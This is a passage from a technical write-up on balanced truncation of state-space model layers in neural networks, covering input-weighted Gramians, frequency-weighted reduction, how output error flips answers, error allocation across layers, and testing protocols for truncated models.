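Inputs can also be unequal across channels. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured this in Qwen3-8B-Base, a transformer, by treating its layers as time steps and the output of attention as the input. They divided the input's total variance by the variance in its strongest direction and got 10.8, so that direction holds about 9% of the variance. White noise would give 4,096, the number of dimensions. This is strong evidence that the input isn't white noise, but it doesn't show how many directions hold most of the variance,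 because the other 91% could be spread thinly over thousands of them. The result may differ in state-space models.

### Weighting the Gramians

Dhor and Chen correct for unequal channels by replacing BB\* with BG\_uB\* in the equation for P, where G\_u is the covariance of the actual inputs at one time step. For example, suppose two modes take input from separate channels and have HSVs of 5.26 and 2.63. If the standard deviations of their channels are 0.1 and 2, the weighted HSVs are 0.53 and 5.26, so the modes' order reverses.

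The usual error bound, twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values (HSVs), still holds when both the HSVs and the error are weighted. Dhor and Chen argue that inputs as concentrated as those in Qwen3 tighten the bound by a factor of ten or more. But for the average error on real inputs, that factor only reflects a change of units. Suppose the ordinary bound is 1 and the strongest input direction has variance 1. The total variance is then 10.8, so the inputs have a typical size of 3.3, and the ordinary bound allows an average error of 3.3. Their formula gives a weighted bound of 0.05, but this applies to inputs rescaled to variance 1 in all 4,096 directions. Those inputs have a typical size of 64, so the allowed average error is 0.05 × 64, again about 3.3. Weighting can still improve the choice of directions to keep, but not if the layer responds only to the strongest input direction.

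This correction also ignores correlation over time. In 1984, Enns proposed a more general method called frequency-weighted balanced truncation, which *Frequency-weighted H2-Pseudo-optimal Model Order Reduction* (2019) summarises. It works as follows:

1. Choose an input filter that turns white noise into a signal resembling the real inputs, and an output filter that amplifies the errors that matter most downstream.
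2. Connect the filters to the layer and compute the Gramians of the enlarged system.
3. Take the block of each Gramian that belongs to the layer's own state.
4. Balance and truncate the layer using these two blocks in place of P and Q.

With no filters, this is ordinary balanced truncation. For the two modes in the table, a one-state input filter reproduces the smooth input exactly. With that filter, the diagonal entries of the weighted P become 0.55 and 50.1 instead of 5.26 each.

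The method is designed to make the filtered error small, but it loses two guarantees. The proof of the ordinary bound relies on certain terms in the Lyapunov equations always having the same sign. The filters add terms that can have either sign, so the error is no longer guaranteed to stay within twice the sum of the discarded values. The truncated layer can also be unstable if there are filters on both sides, though it stays stable with only one.

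The output filter could account for the later layers. Control engineers weight errors in a similar way when they simplify a controller, because the machine it controls determines which errors matter. *Near-optimal Frequency-weighted Interpolatory Model Reduction* (2013) derives the weight from the machine and the controller together. In a neural network, though, the later layers are nonlinear, so a fixed filter can only approximate them around typical activations. No published experiment seems to have used Enns's method on a trained SSM. Empirical Gramians, such as those in GHOST, don't need an input filter because they are computed from the model's state on real data.

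### From output error to wrong answers

The model's answers change only if the error at its output is large enough to change a decision. Neither the worst-case error nor the average error shows whether this happens.

Suppose a language model scores the correct next token 2 points above any other at each of 1,000 positions. An error that lowers this lead by 0.1 at every position has a total squared error of 10 and doesn't change which token ranks first. An error that lowers it by 3 at a single position has a squared error of 9, but a wrong token now ranks first there. If that position holds the number the user asked for, the second error is much worse. This may be why some compressed Mamba-2 models lost most of their passkey recall while their perplexity rose only a little.

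An error in one layer can affect a classifier's output or have little effect on it. If the classifier averages its features over 1,024 pixels before it decides, independent errors of 0.1 at each pixel shrink to about 0.003, but a constant error of 0.1 stays at 0.1. Balanced truncation is often inaccurate on constant inputs, so averaging may not remove its errors.

The product bounds for the whole network are much too loose to guarantee that an individual answer stays the same. A tight enough bound could guarantee this, because the answer can't change if no score changes by more than 0.5 and the top score leads the next by more than 1.

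### Dividing the error between layers

Schwerdtner and colleagues keep the same share of the HSV sum in every layer, which assumes that later stages scale errors from all layers by the same factor. Suppose truncation causes an error of 1 in each of two layers, and later stages multiply the first error by 5 and the second by 0.2. The total error at the output is then at most 5.2. If moving some state from the second layer to the first halves the first error and doubles the second, this bound falls to 2.9.

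Gwak and colleagues found that deleting the same share of modes from every layer worked about as well as LAST at low pruning ratios but worse at high ones. They suggest that this uniform pruning starts to delete important modes as soon as one layer runs out of unimportant ones.

LAST and AIRE-Prune don't measure downstream sensitivity either, and they can prune different layers. On Path-X, LAST deleted many modes from the first layer, while AIRE-Prune mostly pruned the later ones. On Text and Retrieval, AIRE-Prune kept more of the early layers. One could test which allocation is better by adding a small error to each layer's output in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes.

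### How to test a truncated model

A sound test starts by truncating one layer at a time and running the model on real inputs that were not used for the ranking. Measuring the error after the recurrence, the gate and the next normalisation, and again at the output, shows where it grows. The tester then truncates all the layers together, because errors from different layers can add up or cancel. Six truncations that each lower accuracy by half a point alone might lower it by 20 points together, so single-layer results can be misleading.

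The test needs controls that delete the same number of directions. Deleting random directions shows whether the ranking helps, and shuffling how many directions each layer keeps shows whether the allocation helps. The random control has to delete the same kind of component as the method. When Gwak and colleagues deleted random entries from S5's matrices, accuracy fell by 59.9 points, and by 29.5 when they deleted random whole modes containing a similar number of parameters. Almost any ranking of modes would look good compared with deleting random entries. Another useful control adds noise of the same size as the truncation error to the layer's output. If the noise does less damage, the deleted directions carried information that the model used.

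The inputs should be as long as those the model will receive in use, with some facts placed far from the questions about them. They should also come from several kinds of text, since the ranking can change between and within texts. Padhy and colleagues tested pruned Mamba models only on Long Range Arena classification and left language data to future work, so their results don't show whether pruned models can still recall distant facts.

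An auditor should measure more than perplexity and accuracy. If truncation changes 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though at least 8% of the answers changed. The auditor should therefore compare the original and truncated models answer by answer. Detecting rare failures also requires very large samples. To be 95% confident that truncation changes fewer than one answer in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 independent test inputs with no changes.
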